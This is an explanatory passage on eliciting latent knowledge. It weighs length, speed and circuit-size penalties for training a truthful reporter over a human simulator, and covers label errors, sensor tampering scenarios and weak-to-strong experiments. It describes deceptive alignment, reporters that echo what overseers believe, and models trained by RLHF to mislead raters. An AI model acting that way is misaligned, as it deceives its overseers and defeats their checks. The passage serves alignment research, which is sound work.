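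The evidence for such short readers is fairly broad. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the approximate linearity, in this sense, of many high-level properties as a central finding of recent research. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes Marks and Tegmark's 2023 finding that a simple linear probe could tell true statements from false ones across varied topics and datasets. It also covers work on checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early on. This early separability matters for the sequence of reporters because the proposal needs a short translation to exist while the predictor is still simple.

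There are several reasons not to extend this to translation in general. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in when they count two representations as the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that "feature" is hard to define. Some concepts also seem to need more than one direction, and *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* cites studies that find this for refusal and truthfulness. However, a reader with five directions has a description only five times as long, which is still short.

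The difference between storing a concept linearly and reading it linearly could matter more. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates these claims and proves that a layer can satisfy both for a number of features exponential in its number of neurons. It also proves a gap between linear and non-linear readers, so a network could store a concept simply even if reading it requires a more complex program.

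Questions about the world also usually concern relations between things, and a plain sum of concept vectors loses them. "The diamond is in the bag and the photograph is on the pedestal" involves the same four things as "the photograph is in the bag and the diamond is on the pedestal", so a layer that only added up four vectors would represent the two states identically. The network has to represent the pairings too. If it gave each pairing its own unrelated direction, a thousand objects and a thousand places would need a million directions. At 65,500 bits each, a translator for all of them would take about 65 billion bits, or some 40 percent of the illustrative model's own length. If the pairings followed a common scheme, a short rule could cover them all. The translator's length therefore depends heavily on how regular the network's representations are, as it did for the cell patterns in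 the Game of Life.

So for single familiar concepts in present language models, the premise that translation needs a long description seems wrong. A length penalty could still fail there, because a simulator that borrows the predictor's own model of people could be just as short. People already know whether Marks and Tegmark's statements are true, so a direction that separates the true ones from the false ones might track truth or what people believe. Probing also works only for concepts that people can name and label with confidence, so its successes would not include the messy mismatches that worry Christiano and colleagues most.

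## Counting cost as running time

A developer can also penalize the reporter for the time it takes to answer. The loss keeps the same form, but *R* is now the amount of computation the reporter performs on each question. This works only if the reporter's parameters influence how long it runs. Many neural networks perform the same operations on every input, and a reporter built that way would receive the same penalty whatever it learned. The reporter therefore needs a design that lets it stop early. Christiano and colleagues would calculate the time from the reporter's architecture and input instead of using a clock, because gradient descent needs a penalty that varies smoothly with the parameters.

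The hope is that the human simulator needs much more computation than the direct translator. To say whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the simulator has to run inference in the human's whole Bayes net and work out how likely each kind of trick is, given everything in the footage. The direct translator only has to find the diamond in the predictor's state. Training a reporter for one question at a time should widen the gap, as it does for length.

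### Reusing the predictor's inference

A penalty on running time may fail to favor the translator over the human simulator when the predictor is large. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question may require reading many of them, which takes a long time even if each node needs little work. In the Game of Life comparison, the translator was slower for very large objects. If the simulator's running time stayed fixed as the predictor grew, the translator would always end up slower.

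But the simulator's running time may change too. Inference about the real world can go on almost indefinitely, so a reasoner with limited computation can only approximate the answers, and its approximations improve as it computes more. The predictor has already done much of this inference to forecast the footage, and the translator starts from the result. The simulator works only from the actions and the footage, so it has to start over. A larger predictor does more inference in advance, so as the translator's workload grows, its head start could grow too. Christiano and colleagues thought this might give the translator a lasting advantage.

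To illustrate when the head start matters, suppose the translator reads one in a thousand of the predictor's nodes and spends ten steps on each node it reads. Suppose also that the simulator needs a billion steps on easy questions, while on hard ones it has to repeat inference comparable to the predictor's own, at 100 steps for every node in the predictor.

| Nodes in the predictor | Translator's steps | Simulator's steps, easy questions | Simulator's steps, hard questions |
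|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹³ |
| 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ |

On hard questions, the translator is ten thousand times faster than the simulator at every predictor size. On easy questions, the two are equally fast when the predictor has 10¹¹ nodes, and the simulator is faster when the predictor is larger.

### Why easy questions favor the simulator

The speed penalty can fail when the training set contains only easy questions. Suppose the human's net is simple enough for exact inference on all of them. The simulator then reaches the right answer in a fixed number of steps that depends only on the human's net. The translator gets slower as the predictor grows, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favors the simulator.

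Developers collect labels from people, and the questions that people can label confidently from the footage alone tend to give the translator no speed advantage over a human simulator. A person who watches the footage for an hour and then labels a question confidently has done the necessary inference within that hour. A simulator that copies the person's reasoning therefore needs roughly as much computation as the person used.

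Christiano and colleagues reply that exact inference cannot be easy in general, because the world contains many inference problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. Their extreme example is an encrypted message seen without the key, where recovering the original text would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

A training question that is too slow for the simulator to work out favors the translator only if the predictor has already answered it while doing its own task. Suppose the camera shows an encrypted note, and the question is whether the note mentions the diamond. Neither the simulator nor the predictor can break the cipher, so the predictor's internal state contains no decrypted text for the translator to look up. Both reporters fail, and their losses are equal.

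### What the penalty would need

From this, Christiano and colleagues derive two requirements for a training strategy based on speed:

- The training questions must contain inference problems that are hard enough.
- Direct translation must be a cost-effective way to save time, so that no other change to the simulator saves more.

A penalty on running time could turn a human simulator into a truthful reporter, but it could also lead the simulator to drop unlikely explanations, store the conclusions that labelers usually reach, or stop once it is fairly confident. Each of these changes would make it faster but leave it a simulator.

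Christiano and colleagues still wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones. To defeat a length penalty, the breaker only has to assume a bigger predictor. Here the breaker must also assume that no training set is hard in the right way. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone would design such a training set, and they left the question open for further research.

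They also suggest that the lowest-loss reporter would not need to be fully honest. It would be enough if translation were a useful ingredient of that reporter, because the reporter would then have to contain a description of how to translate. It would also use shortcuts that sometimes produce false answers, but a developer who could separate the two would keep the translation and discard the shortcuts. They put the chance that an improved penalty would produce such a reporter at somewhat less than 50 percent.

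One proposed way to separate them is *imitative generalization*, in which training looks for information that helps people perform a task themselves. Here the task would be to answer the questions under the same speed penalty. If people did this best with a translation and a list of shortcuts, the developer could later give them the same information and ask them simply for the truth. The translation and the shortcuts would have to be in a form people can use, which might make them harder to obtain than shortcuts hidden inside a network.

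### Trading speed against length

A *prior* is a preference among models before they see any data, usually written as a probability for each model. A *speed prior* gives faster models a higher probability. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an online essay written soon after the ELK report, gives arguments for and against using speed priors in AI safety and takes a more doubtful view of them than Christiano and colleagues do.

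The fastest way to answer a fixed set of questions is to look up stored answers, so a strong enough penalty on running time selects a lookup table of the training data, which has no answer to any new question. To avoid this, the prior must also penalize length, which brings back the problem that the translator may be much longer than the simulator.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that four candidate reporters match every label. The table of answers holds 50,000 questions at 100 bits each. A developer adds each reporter's length to its running time, counting every step as a certain number of bits.

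| Reporter | Length in bits | Steps per question | Total at 0.0001 bits per step | Total at 0.1 bits per step | Total at 10 bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | 50,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 150,000 | 100,050,000 | 10,000,050,000 |
| Simulator with shortcuts | 55,000 | 10,000,000 | **56,000** | 1,055,000 | 100,055,000 |
| Translator | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,100 | **600,000** | 10,500,000 |
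| Table of answers | 5,000,000 | 20 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,002 | **5,000,200** |

The translator has the lowest total only when each step adds between about 0.05 and 4.5 bits. A developer can't find this range without knowing the length and running time of all four reporters, and the range may not exist. If a larger predictor made the translator 10 million bits long, the translator would be both longer and slower than the table of answers, and no number of bits per step would give it the lowest total.

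This is the main reason for the doubts in *Musings*. *Musings* reports many terms that help the translator more than the simulator when added to a penalty on length, but none that works without that penalty. If the translator can be arbitrarily longer than the simulator, none of these terms is a full solution, and *Musings* includes speed among them.

Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different weightings of speed against complexity, so that a developer need not choose a single one, and treating an action as dangerous if any reporter warns of tampering. In the example above, weightings from 0.0001 to 10 would include one that produces the translator, and its warning would count even if every other reporter said that the diamond was safe. The method depends on alarms being unusual. Christiano and colleagues point out that it fails if training rewards any reporter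 for raising alarms or for differing from the others.

### The circuit prior

Boolean circuits provide a measure that combines program length and running time without anyone having to choose how to weigh one against the other. A *Boolean circuit* is a network of simple gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. It has no loops, so a calculation that a program repeats a million times needs a million copies of the same gates. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output.

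A *circuit prior* makes small circuits more probable than large ones, for example by giving a reporter *f* a probability proportional to 2^(−*c*(*f*)), where *c*(*f*) is the circuit's size in suitable units. Size reflects both the length of a program's description and the steps it repeats, so a short but slow program becomes a large circuit. A table of answers does too, because each entry needs its own gates.

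Time alone cannot define a prior over programs in this way. Infinitely many programs finish within any given number of steps, because a program can contain any amount of code that never runs, and no prior can spread probability evenly over infinitely many programs. Only finitely many circuits have a given size, so a prior based on circuit size needs no extra term for simplicity.

The best argument that a circuit prior would favor the translator concerns reporters with finite computation. The counterexample of a growing predictor holds in the limit of unlimited computation, but *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that no real reporter has that. Neither the translator nor the human simulator can do perfect inference, so how well each one answers should depend on how much inference its answers draw on.

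To see what follows, suppose that a gate of the predictor's inference is worth as much as a gate of the reporter's own. Let *P* be the amount of relevant inference that the predictor has already done, and let *t* be the number of gates that translation takes. With *g* gates in all, each reporter has this much inference behind its answers:

simulator: *g*

translator: *g* − *t* + *P*

The translator does better whenever *P* is larger than *t*. If the predictor contributes 10¹² gates of inference and translation takes 10¹⁰, a translator with 2 × 10¹⁰ gates has 10¹⁰ left for inference of its own, for a total of 1.01 × 10¹². A simulator would have to be about fifty times as large as the translator to match it. The condition resembles the bound Christiano hoped for in his discussion with Demski, that the translator is little more complex than the part of the predictor it uses. If that bound held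 for circuit size, the finite-case argument would be mostly complete.

This argument also fails when the training questions are easy. If 10⁹ gates of inference are enough to answer every training question correctly, more inference doesn't improve the score. The simulator then needs 10⁹ gates and the translator 10¹⁰, so the circuit prior favors the simulator. The essay calls the argument fragile because it assumes both that inference in the human's net is hard and that the training data is complex enough to show it.

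The author still regards circuit size as the best answer to the question of how heavily to penalize running time. In the table of four reporters, using circuit size would add very roughly one bit per step. This falls within the range where the translator wins, but only because of the numbers invented for the table. The author knew of no reason why the balance built into circuit size should be right for ELK, and no strong reason why it should be wrong. A later version of the circuit prior is meant to improve the balance by giving a reporter credit for what it reveals about the predictor.

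### Whether fast models generalize

A prior that picked the translator would still have to produce models that work on new inputs, at a cost developers would accept. *Musings* gives an example in which favoring faster programs hurts generalization. Spheres bounce in a cube, and during training most of them collide only with near neighbors. The simplest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions. A faster one checks only neighbors, which works throughout training but fails once the spheres mix. Training data that included widespread mixing would reduce the problem, because the model would have to handle it.

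The translator has this problem too. A fast translator might answer the training questions by checking for the diamond only in the few places where it has turned up before. It would report truthfully on those places but would be useless if a theft moved the diamond somewhere new.

Neural networks also provide some evidence on speed. As developers increase a network's size, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again, a pattern known as *double descent*. If size is the measure of running time, the fastest network that fits the data is the one at the peak, which is the worst choice. A commenter on the essay objected that these experiments vary a network's width, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. The essay allows that depth may be a better measure, because networks with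 a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform equally well.

However, a penalty on depth stays small even for large tables, because a table of *n* answers needs a depth of only about log *n*. Another commenter proposed penalizing the physical length of wires, because a large table takes up space and signals need time to cross it.

A speed penalty could also fail when the reporter searches for its own way of answering. The quickest search usually finds a simple method rather than the quickest one, because simple methods are the easiest to reach. The penalty could therefore select a reporter that quickly settles on a simple method, which in the hard cases for ELK is the human simulator. The author thinks this problem may be no worse for a speed prior than for other priors, since even a simple search may use a different measure of simplicity from the developer's.

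Storage can undo a speed advantage in a similar way. One hope was that speed priors would prevent *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with other goals behaves well during training to keep them. Such a model has to work out each time that good behavior serves its goals, which takes longer than simply behaving well. But if it can store that conclusion, the extra time shrinks to a single lookup. A human simulator could also save time by storing what labelers generally believe about common situations.

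The essayist remained skeptical that a speed prior could solve such problems alone, but thought that giving more weight to speed would probably make models safer, at some risk of making them less capable.

### Questions that only a translator answers quickly

The speed advantage holds only if developers have questions that require long inference from the predictor but still have reliable labels. Christiano and colleagues describe the ideal inputs as ones that require as much computation as possible from a bad reporter but are easy for anyone who knows what happened. They had no good method for producing such inputs and would have asked highly skilled labelers to invent them case by case.

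The labelers can meet the description by seeing something that the camera does not. Suppose they put the diamond on a table with a thousand rolling balls, film the first second, and then lower a cover over the table. The camera later records some of the balls rolling out from under the edge. To forecast which balls appear and when, the predictor has to track the collisions under the cover, including those with the diamond. At the end, the labelers lift the cover and write down where the diamond is.

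The translator reads the diamond's position from the predictor's state. A simulator that has only the footage has to recalculate the collisions to work out what the labelers saw. The labels are reliable because the labelers looked, but the question is still hard because the reporter's footage does not include what they saw.

A fixed set of such questions gives the translator only a temporary advantage. If the ball problems take a simulator 10¹² steps, and the translator's time grows as in the first table, the translator is faster until the predictor has 10¹⁴ nodes. Developers would have to keep making the questions harder as the predictor grew, by using more balls or longer collisions.

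A hybrid reporter is harder to exclude. It could read the positions of the balls and the diamond from the predictor, because this saves time, and still simulate a human on questions about whether anyone has tampered with the camera. So the hard questions have to cover every concept that the developer wants reported honestly, especially tampering. For each of these concepts, translation would have to save enough time to outweigh the length of its own description.

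If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy, labelers will be fooled even if they look under the cover, and no label will record the theft. A reporter that has learned to predict what these labelers would say will call the copy a diamond. The dataset was supposed to make that reporter slower than the translator, so whether training favors the translator still depends on how long the reporter takes to run.

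Developers could check part of this before training the reporter they plan to use. They could train a second reporter that receives only the footage and the actions, without the predictor's internal state, and measure how much computation it needs to match the labels. If it needs little, the questions are too easy. Failing to match the labels with little computation would be weaker evidence that the questions are hard enough, because the training run might have missed a fast method.

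In the contest that followed the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and sorted the winning ones into six families, none of which consists mainly of building harder questions. The winning proposals change what the reporter can read, what it is rewarded for, or the order of its training. A set of suitably hard questions would also remove the speed gap that several of the center's counterexamples assume.

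## Counting cost in labels and training steps

Fine-tuning a predictor into a reporter takes labeled examples and training steps, and how many depends on where training starts. If the reporter differs little from what the predictor can already do, fine-tuning needs few of either, even if the reporter's full description is long. A predictor trained on data about people may already contain most of a human simulator.

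### Reusing the predictor's model of people

To forecast what people will do and say, a predictor has to model what they notice, what they conclude and how they put it into words. It can become a human simulator by applying this ability to the labeler. To become a direct translator, it has to learn how its own internal variables correspond to words, which forecasting may never have required. Christiano's *A problem and three ideas* (2021) describes the translator as partly redundant because it contains one account of language in its model of the people who speak it and another in the translation.

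The post illustrates the difference with invented numbers. The model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. A component that translates adds 10,000 bits, and one that predicts human answers adds 1,000. One can also use these figures to work out what a small set of labels would produce, since a learner can either store yes-or-no labels using one bit each or use bits to specify a reporter that predicts all of them.

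| Labels | Storing the answers | Human simulator | Direct translator | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Stored answers |
| 5,000 | 5,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Simulator |
| 50,000 | 50,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Simulator |

Above 1,000 labels, the simulator is the easiest way to fit the data. Adding more labels doesn't change this, because the simulator and the truthful reporter both answer every labeled question correctly. The simulator is quick to learn because the model could already predict how the labeler would answer. A developer who sees the model start to answer well after about 1,000 examples might mistake this for evidence that the answers had been in the model all along.

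As a commenter on Christiano's post objected, gradient descent does not literally search by using up bits. The post approximates it as a search with a penalty on the squared distance between the final weights and the starting ones. Another commenter pointed out that this penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior over the weights. Under this approximation, training favors whichever reporter is closer to the starting weights. We can't tell from the invented numbers which one that is in a real network. A short linear reader for a single familiar concept, like those researchers have found in language models, might be very close.

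### Why ARC does not rely on shared weights

Christiano and colleagues think reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together, but they leave it out of their main counterexamples.

Keeping the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people would not be enough, because the reporter could still learn its own model of the labeler. For a large enough predictor, this could still be simpler than translating. A method that stopped the reporter from learning its own model would have to rely on something other than simplicity, and it would probably work against reuse too. A human simulator that learns its own model therefore seems to be the harder case.

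The separate simulator also requires fewer assumptions. For example, a predictor trained only on the Game of Life has no model of people to share with its reporter, but a reporter trained on people's answers could still learn to imitate them.

Developers could also try to keep information about people out of the predictor. According to a summary posted under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a follow-up concluded that this would deal with reuse but would be hard to do.

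### What a wrong label costs

The comparison so far assumes that every label is correct. When labelers make mistakes, the effect depends on whether the mistakes are predictable. Random slips of the finger are not, so they penalize both reporters equally. But if labelers regularly overlook chairs that stand behind tables, a human simulator predicts the mistake and the translator does not.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a dataset has 10,000 yes-or-no labels and that 1 percent are wrong in ways the simulator predicts perfectly. The simulator needs no extra bits to account for the labels. The translator's best option is to give each label a 1 percent chance of contradicting its own answer. The average cost per label is then the binary entropy of the error rate:

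H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

H(0.01) ≈ 0.0664 + 0.0144 = 0.0808 bits

Over 10,000 labels, this comes to about 808 bits. The 100 wrong labels contribute about 6.6 bits each, or 664 bits, and the 9,900 correct ones contribute the remaining 144. If a complexity penalty favored the translator by 500 bits, the wrong labels would reverse the choice.

The cost grows in proportion to the number of labels, so collecting more data of the same quality makes matters worse. *A problem and three ideas* makes the general point that even a small advantage for the simulator eventually dominates in a large enough dataset. Suppose some training method favors the translator by 5,000 bits when the labels are perfect:

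| Share of labels with predictable errors | Cost to the translator over 10,000 labels | Labels needed to cancel a 5,000-bit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 808 bits | About 62,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 114 bits | About 440,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 bits | About 3.4 million |

This is one reason Christiano and colleagues put label errors second. A method that favors the translator when the labels are perfect will also tolerate a small number of errors, and that number depends on how strongly the method favors the translator. Until someone has such a method, nobody can say how clean the labels must be.

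The reporter that wins because of label errors need not be a full human simulator. A translator with one extra rule, "ignore chairs behind tables", might add only 200 bits and save all 808. It would answer honestly about everything except those chairs. A full simulator is more likely to win when labelers make many unrelated mistakes, because the translator needs a separate rule for each one, while a single model of the labeler predicts them all.

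### Getting labels clean enough

A developer can first use the forgiving loss that Christiano and colleagues suggest, which penalizes only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative, so a truthful answer in unusual words receives no penalty.

The rule lets poor probability estimates pass. If the diamond stayed in the room and the reporter had given that a 10 percent chance, a person can't say 10 percent was unambiguously worse than 90 percent, since unlikely things do happen. Christiano and colleagues get around this by sampling one definite course of events from the predictor's distribution during training and having the reporter answer questions about that, so "the diamond is gone" is either right or wrong.

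A forgiving loss does not help when the labeler is confident and mistaken. For these cases, Christiano and colleagues propose training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be wrong. The person may often become unsure and give no label, which does no harm as long as enough confident judgments remain. They suggest that the remaining judgments might need an error rate of about one in a billion, which they do not consider extraordinary with a critic pointing out possible mistakes. They also expect the critic's job to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict events, human judgments and the truth. They acknowledge that a very capable critic might be able to make a person doubt anything, and they would rely on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, to prevent this. A critic also helps only with mistakes that people can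 recognize once they are pointed out.

Checking a billion labels this carefully would be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues suggest concentrating on the few that matter. If a handful of wrong labels determined whether training produced the translator or the simulator, those labels would have an unusually large effect on how the reporter answers when the two disagree. *Influence functions*, which estimate how much each training example changed a model's behavior, might identify them. The developer could then discard them or relabel them more carefully. This works best when errors are rare. In the illustration with 100 similar mistakes, removing any one would change little, so a review would have to look for whole groups.

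Needing fewer labels would also help. If a reporter can learn from 10,000 examples, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, because the dataset will probably contain no errors. Letting the reporter share the predictor's weights is an obvious way to learn from fewer examples, but it may favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think the translator may need a lot of data, because in the hardest cases for ELK it is complex compared with the predictor.

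*A problem and three ideas* aims for labels that are never wrong in a way the model can identify, which is a lower standard than perfect labels. Suppose a labeler glances into a room and misses a hidden chair, and people who study the video later miss it too. If the model doesn't know about the chair either, the wrong label does not favor the simulator, because a truthful reporter would make the same mistake. The label does harm only if the model knows about the chair, so the model itself might help find the harmful labels, although Christiano had no clean procedure for this.

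### Labels from someone who knows more

Counting errors can also favor the translator. Suppose 1 percent of the labels correctly report thefts that would fool anyone watching the footage. A simulator of the person watching would then need the 808 extra bits per 10,000 labels to correct its errors. In Christiano's example, where the simulator was 9,000 bits shorter, it would lose that advantage after about 111,000 labels, around 1,100 of them for hidden thefts.

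Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels, since the operator knows what the plan was for. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that predicts this observer's answer gets the label wrong.

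The counterexample is a reporter that reasons with human concepts but more thoroughly than any one observer. It checks for all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. It fails only when the predictor has also missed the tampering, and then the translator fails too, so no training example favors the translator. This reporter takes more computation than the original simulator but is hardly longer, since it uses the same human model. Later, a more capable system tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. The predictor's forecast reflects this fact but the human model doesn't, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

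People could try to close the gap by learning more, with AI assistants helping them run experiments, check arguments and consider new hypotheses. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science" and assume, for the sake of argument, that methods such as debate produce assistants that do it well and report honestly. An operator with this help can carry out and correctly label thefts that no unaided person would understand, and a simulator of unaided people gives wrong answers about them.

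Christiano and colleagues reply that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. The predictor learned through many small changes to its weights, each made because it improved the forecasts, whereas people extend their knowledge through changes they understand. These two processes may not reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, could take far less computation to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK can use only a limited amount of computation, and the assistants might run out before people understood everything the predictor uses. The bad reporter would then simulate the best-informed people that this computation could produce. It would match every label and miss any tampering those people could not understand.

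This counterexample depends on how much labeling and training the developer can do. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that people could understand the missing facts with enough time or help. A developer who could do far more than the original training run required might escape the counterexample.

People might avoid the slow route by adopting the machine's knowledge directly. Under imitative generalization, training would search for the change to the human Bayes net that lets people predict the footage best. The aim is to add facts about transistors and leave familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" in place. In the worst case, the best net contains no such nodes, so people could use it to predict the footage but could not say what it implied about the diamond.

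Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing over the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules through science might have taken people tens of thousands of years, but with the program, they might find out how it corresponds to everyday things in a few years. The right correspondence might even be obvious once somebody found it, in which case developers could build a loss function around whatever makes it recognizable. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a description of how people would recognize it for any net they might receive, and did not have one. Without it, people would again be labeling examples and searching for a reporter that fits, which could yield the human simulator.

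### Extrapolating from better and better labels

Several entrants to the ELK contest proposed training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judgments, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center writes the series as H(1), H(2), …, H(*N*), where a larger number means a better-informed judge. The reporter might instead learn H(*M*) for some *M* larger than *N*. For example, if the judges in training had up to ten hours each, it might answer as a judge with thirty hours would. This would look like successful extrapolation except in cases where the tampering would fool a thirty-hour judge too.

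Attaching the number *n* to each label makes this harder, because the reporter then also has to reproduce the early judges' mistakes. But the simplest way to do so may be to model how the dataset was produced. Given a value of *n* that no judge in the dataset had, a reporter that does this might treat the number as a data-entry error and answer accordingly.

Christiano considered a two-level version in *A problem and three ideas*. The developer trains on labels from a simple process, then uses a more reliable, complex process to find questions on which the simple one is wrong. A model that predicts the simple process fails on these questions, but one that predicts the complex process passes, so the scheme works only if the complex process is hard to predict. Christiano proposed including many copies of the model itself in that process, because a model cannot predict itself very well. The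 argument needed several other assumptions, which he called "somewhat-heroic".

Training in simulated worlds would avoid the need for human judgment, because the programmer knows what happened in them. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone can build a wide enough range of realistic simulations. A predictor trained only in simulations would probably be worse than one trained on the real world. If training used both, a reporter might report truthfully in the simulations but not outside them. Machine learning could produce better simulators, but developers would then have to elicit the simulators' knowledge.

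### Sensors that nobody installed

Labelers could also learn more from extra sensors. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers showing them readings from cameras, microphones or seismographs that the predictor was never asked to forecast. The predictor might still work out that these sensors exist, by noticing them or by studying the developers' past actions. The human simulator would then forecast every sensor's readings and report what a person would conclude from them, which need not require much extra computation. If it was unsure whether a sensor existed, it could make up a reading and include it in what the simulated person sees.

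Developers could go further and train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor. They would place real sensors at random, record their readings, and train on the results. They could then ask the model for readings from thousands of sensors that nobody had installed, including one inside the thief's bag.

Every description in the training set belonged to a real sensor, and the predictor's task was to forecast the data that follows a given description. If the predictor understands its situation well, it may know that no sensor hangs in the bag, and it may treat a description of one as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset. Forecasting what a sensor in the bag would have shown means reasoning about an imaginary world, which no training example required. Christiano thinks it quite plausible that treating the description as a sign of an odd dataset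 would come more naturally to the predictor.

Even a correct forecast might not help. A system that looks for sensors and tampers with each one it finds would also have tampered with the one in the bag, so the correct forecast might be the tampered reading. In Christiano's most extreme example, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room with imitations. If somebody broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of the crack and quickly supply a yolk.

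Experiments run after the event have similar weaknesses. An assistant might help people build an X-ray machine that shows the pedestal is empty, but the tampering could also affect whatever records the result. An assistant looking for alarming evidence might also create it. Developers could account for this by counting the steps needed to reach an alarming result, assuming that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking evidence of it.

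Christiano gives a formula under which this goes wrong. Tampering that takes an AI 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes 10 steps to undo, so it rightly looks suspicious. But an attempt of 2,600 steps takes 250 steps to undo, which is longer than the 200 steps a simple attempt takes in an untouched room, so the room with the most tampering would look safer than the one with none.

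Another proposal is to compare each plan with similar plans. A plan that tampers invisibly may resemble one that tampers visibly, for instance because both install the same screen and differ only in the picture on it. People could then reject the invisible plan without understanding it. This doesn't work if the plan fails whenever anyone changes any part of it. In an extreme case, an AI begins by installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing one of those actions to make the tampering visible would prevent the tampering altogether, so people would have no visible version to compare the plan with.

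The Alignment Research Center claims only that these failures are possible and says the hopes behind the proposals may hold in practice. An ordinary security system would face nothing like the tiny machines or the self-imposed code. A predictor that can distinguish its real sensors from fake ones is easier to imagine.

### Better data alone

These proposals all change the labels or the evidence behind them, and all judge the reporter by its answers. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues therefore applies to them, so none can guarantee an honest reporter.

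In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center advised entrants that better data would probably not be enough and that a solution would need a term in the loss that depends on the model's internal structure. It allowed for one exception, that someone might find a way to make it reliably too demanding for a reporter to satisfy the loss by any means other than honesty, probably by using the AI itself to help calculate the loss.

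### Students trained by weaker supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) reports the best-known experiments on fallible labels, in which a small language model stands in for the human labeler and a larger one for the more knowledgeable machine. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the aim of these experiments as finding out whether fine-tuning on data with errors can reliably elicit a capable model's latent knowledge.

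They trained a small supervisor on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a larger student on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

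A student that gets 75 percent of the answers right has recovered half the gap between a supervisor at 60 percent and a ceiling of 90 percent. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 60 percent and recover none of the gap.

The students usually did better than their supervisors. On 22 language-classification tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to GPT-3.5's performance when the researchers added a loss term that encouraged the student to predict confidently even where it disagreed with its supervisor. With the largest gap between the two models, this term raised the recovered share from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10 percent.

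Burns and colleagues also measured how often students repeated their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students did so less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the wrong labels. The confidence term reduced copying further, mainly where the labels were wrong. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose and then fell within a single pass through the data as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping early would have helped, but choosing when to stop requires correct labels, which ELK's hard cases lack.

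These results are encouraging for models that already understand the task well. They are weaker evidence about human simulators, because a large model is unlikely to have learned a particular small model's mistakes, which made copying the supervisor hard. A model trained on human writing, however, has had a lot of practice predicting people, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues listed this among the differences between their experiments and the real problem, and warned that future models might easily imitate human errors.

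*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how much the mistakes of two language models overlap and examines when students learn from weaker supervisors. Much of the student's gain came from knowledge that it had and the supervisor lacked. The mistakes of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable. If this continues, students would share more of their AI supervisors' errors, and training would not correct those errors.

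*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. Human raters had three to ten minutes to judge whether answers were correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced the raters more often but did not solve more of the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and by 18.3 percent on the programming problems.

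We would expect this if training rewards whatever satisfies a hurried rater. A model can learn to write more persuasively about a problem it cannot solve, so the result does not show that the models knew the right answers and withheld them. To identify human simulation, an experimenter would also need evidence from inside the model that it had worked out the correct answer.

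## Charging a reporter for what it reads inside the predictor

Penalties on length and running time count only the reporter's own size and computation, so they don't penalize reading the predictor's internal state. But the human simulator needs to read the predicted footage, while the direct translator needs to read the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor calculates before the footage.

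The predictor calculates the footage last, since it needs no further calculation once it has a forecast. Christiano and colleagues call variables *downstream* if the predictor calculates them late and *upstream* if it calculates them early. They propose a penalty on reading downstream variables, which should penalize the human simulator more than the truthful reporter.

### The downstream penalty

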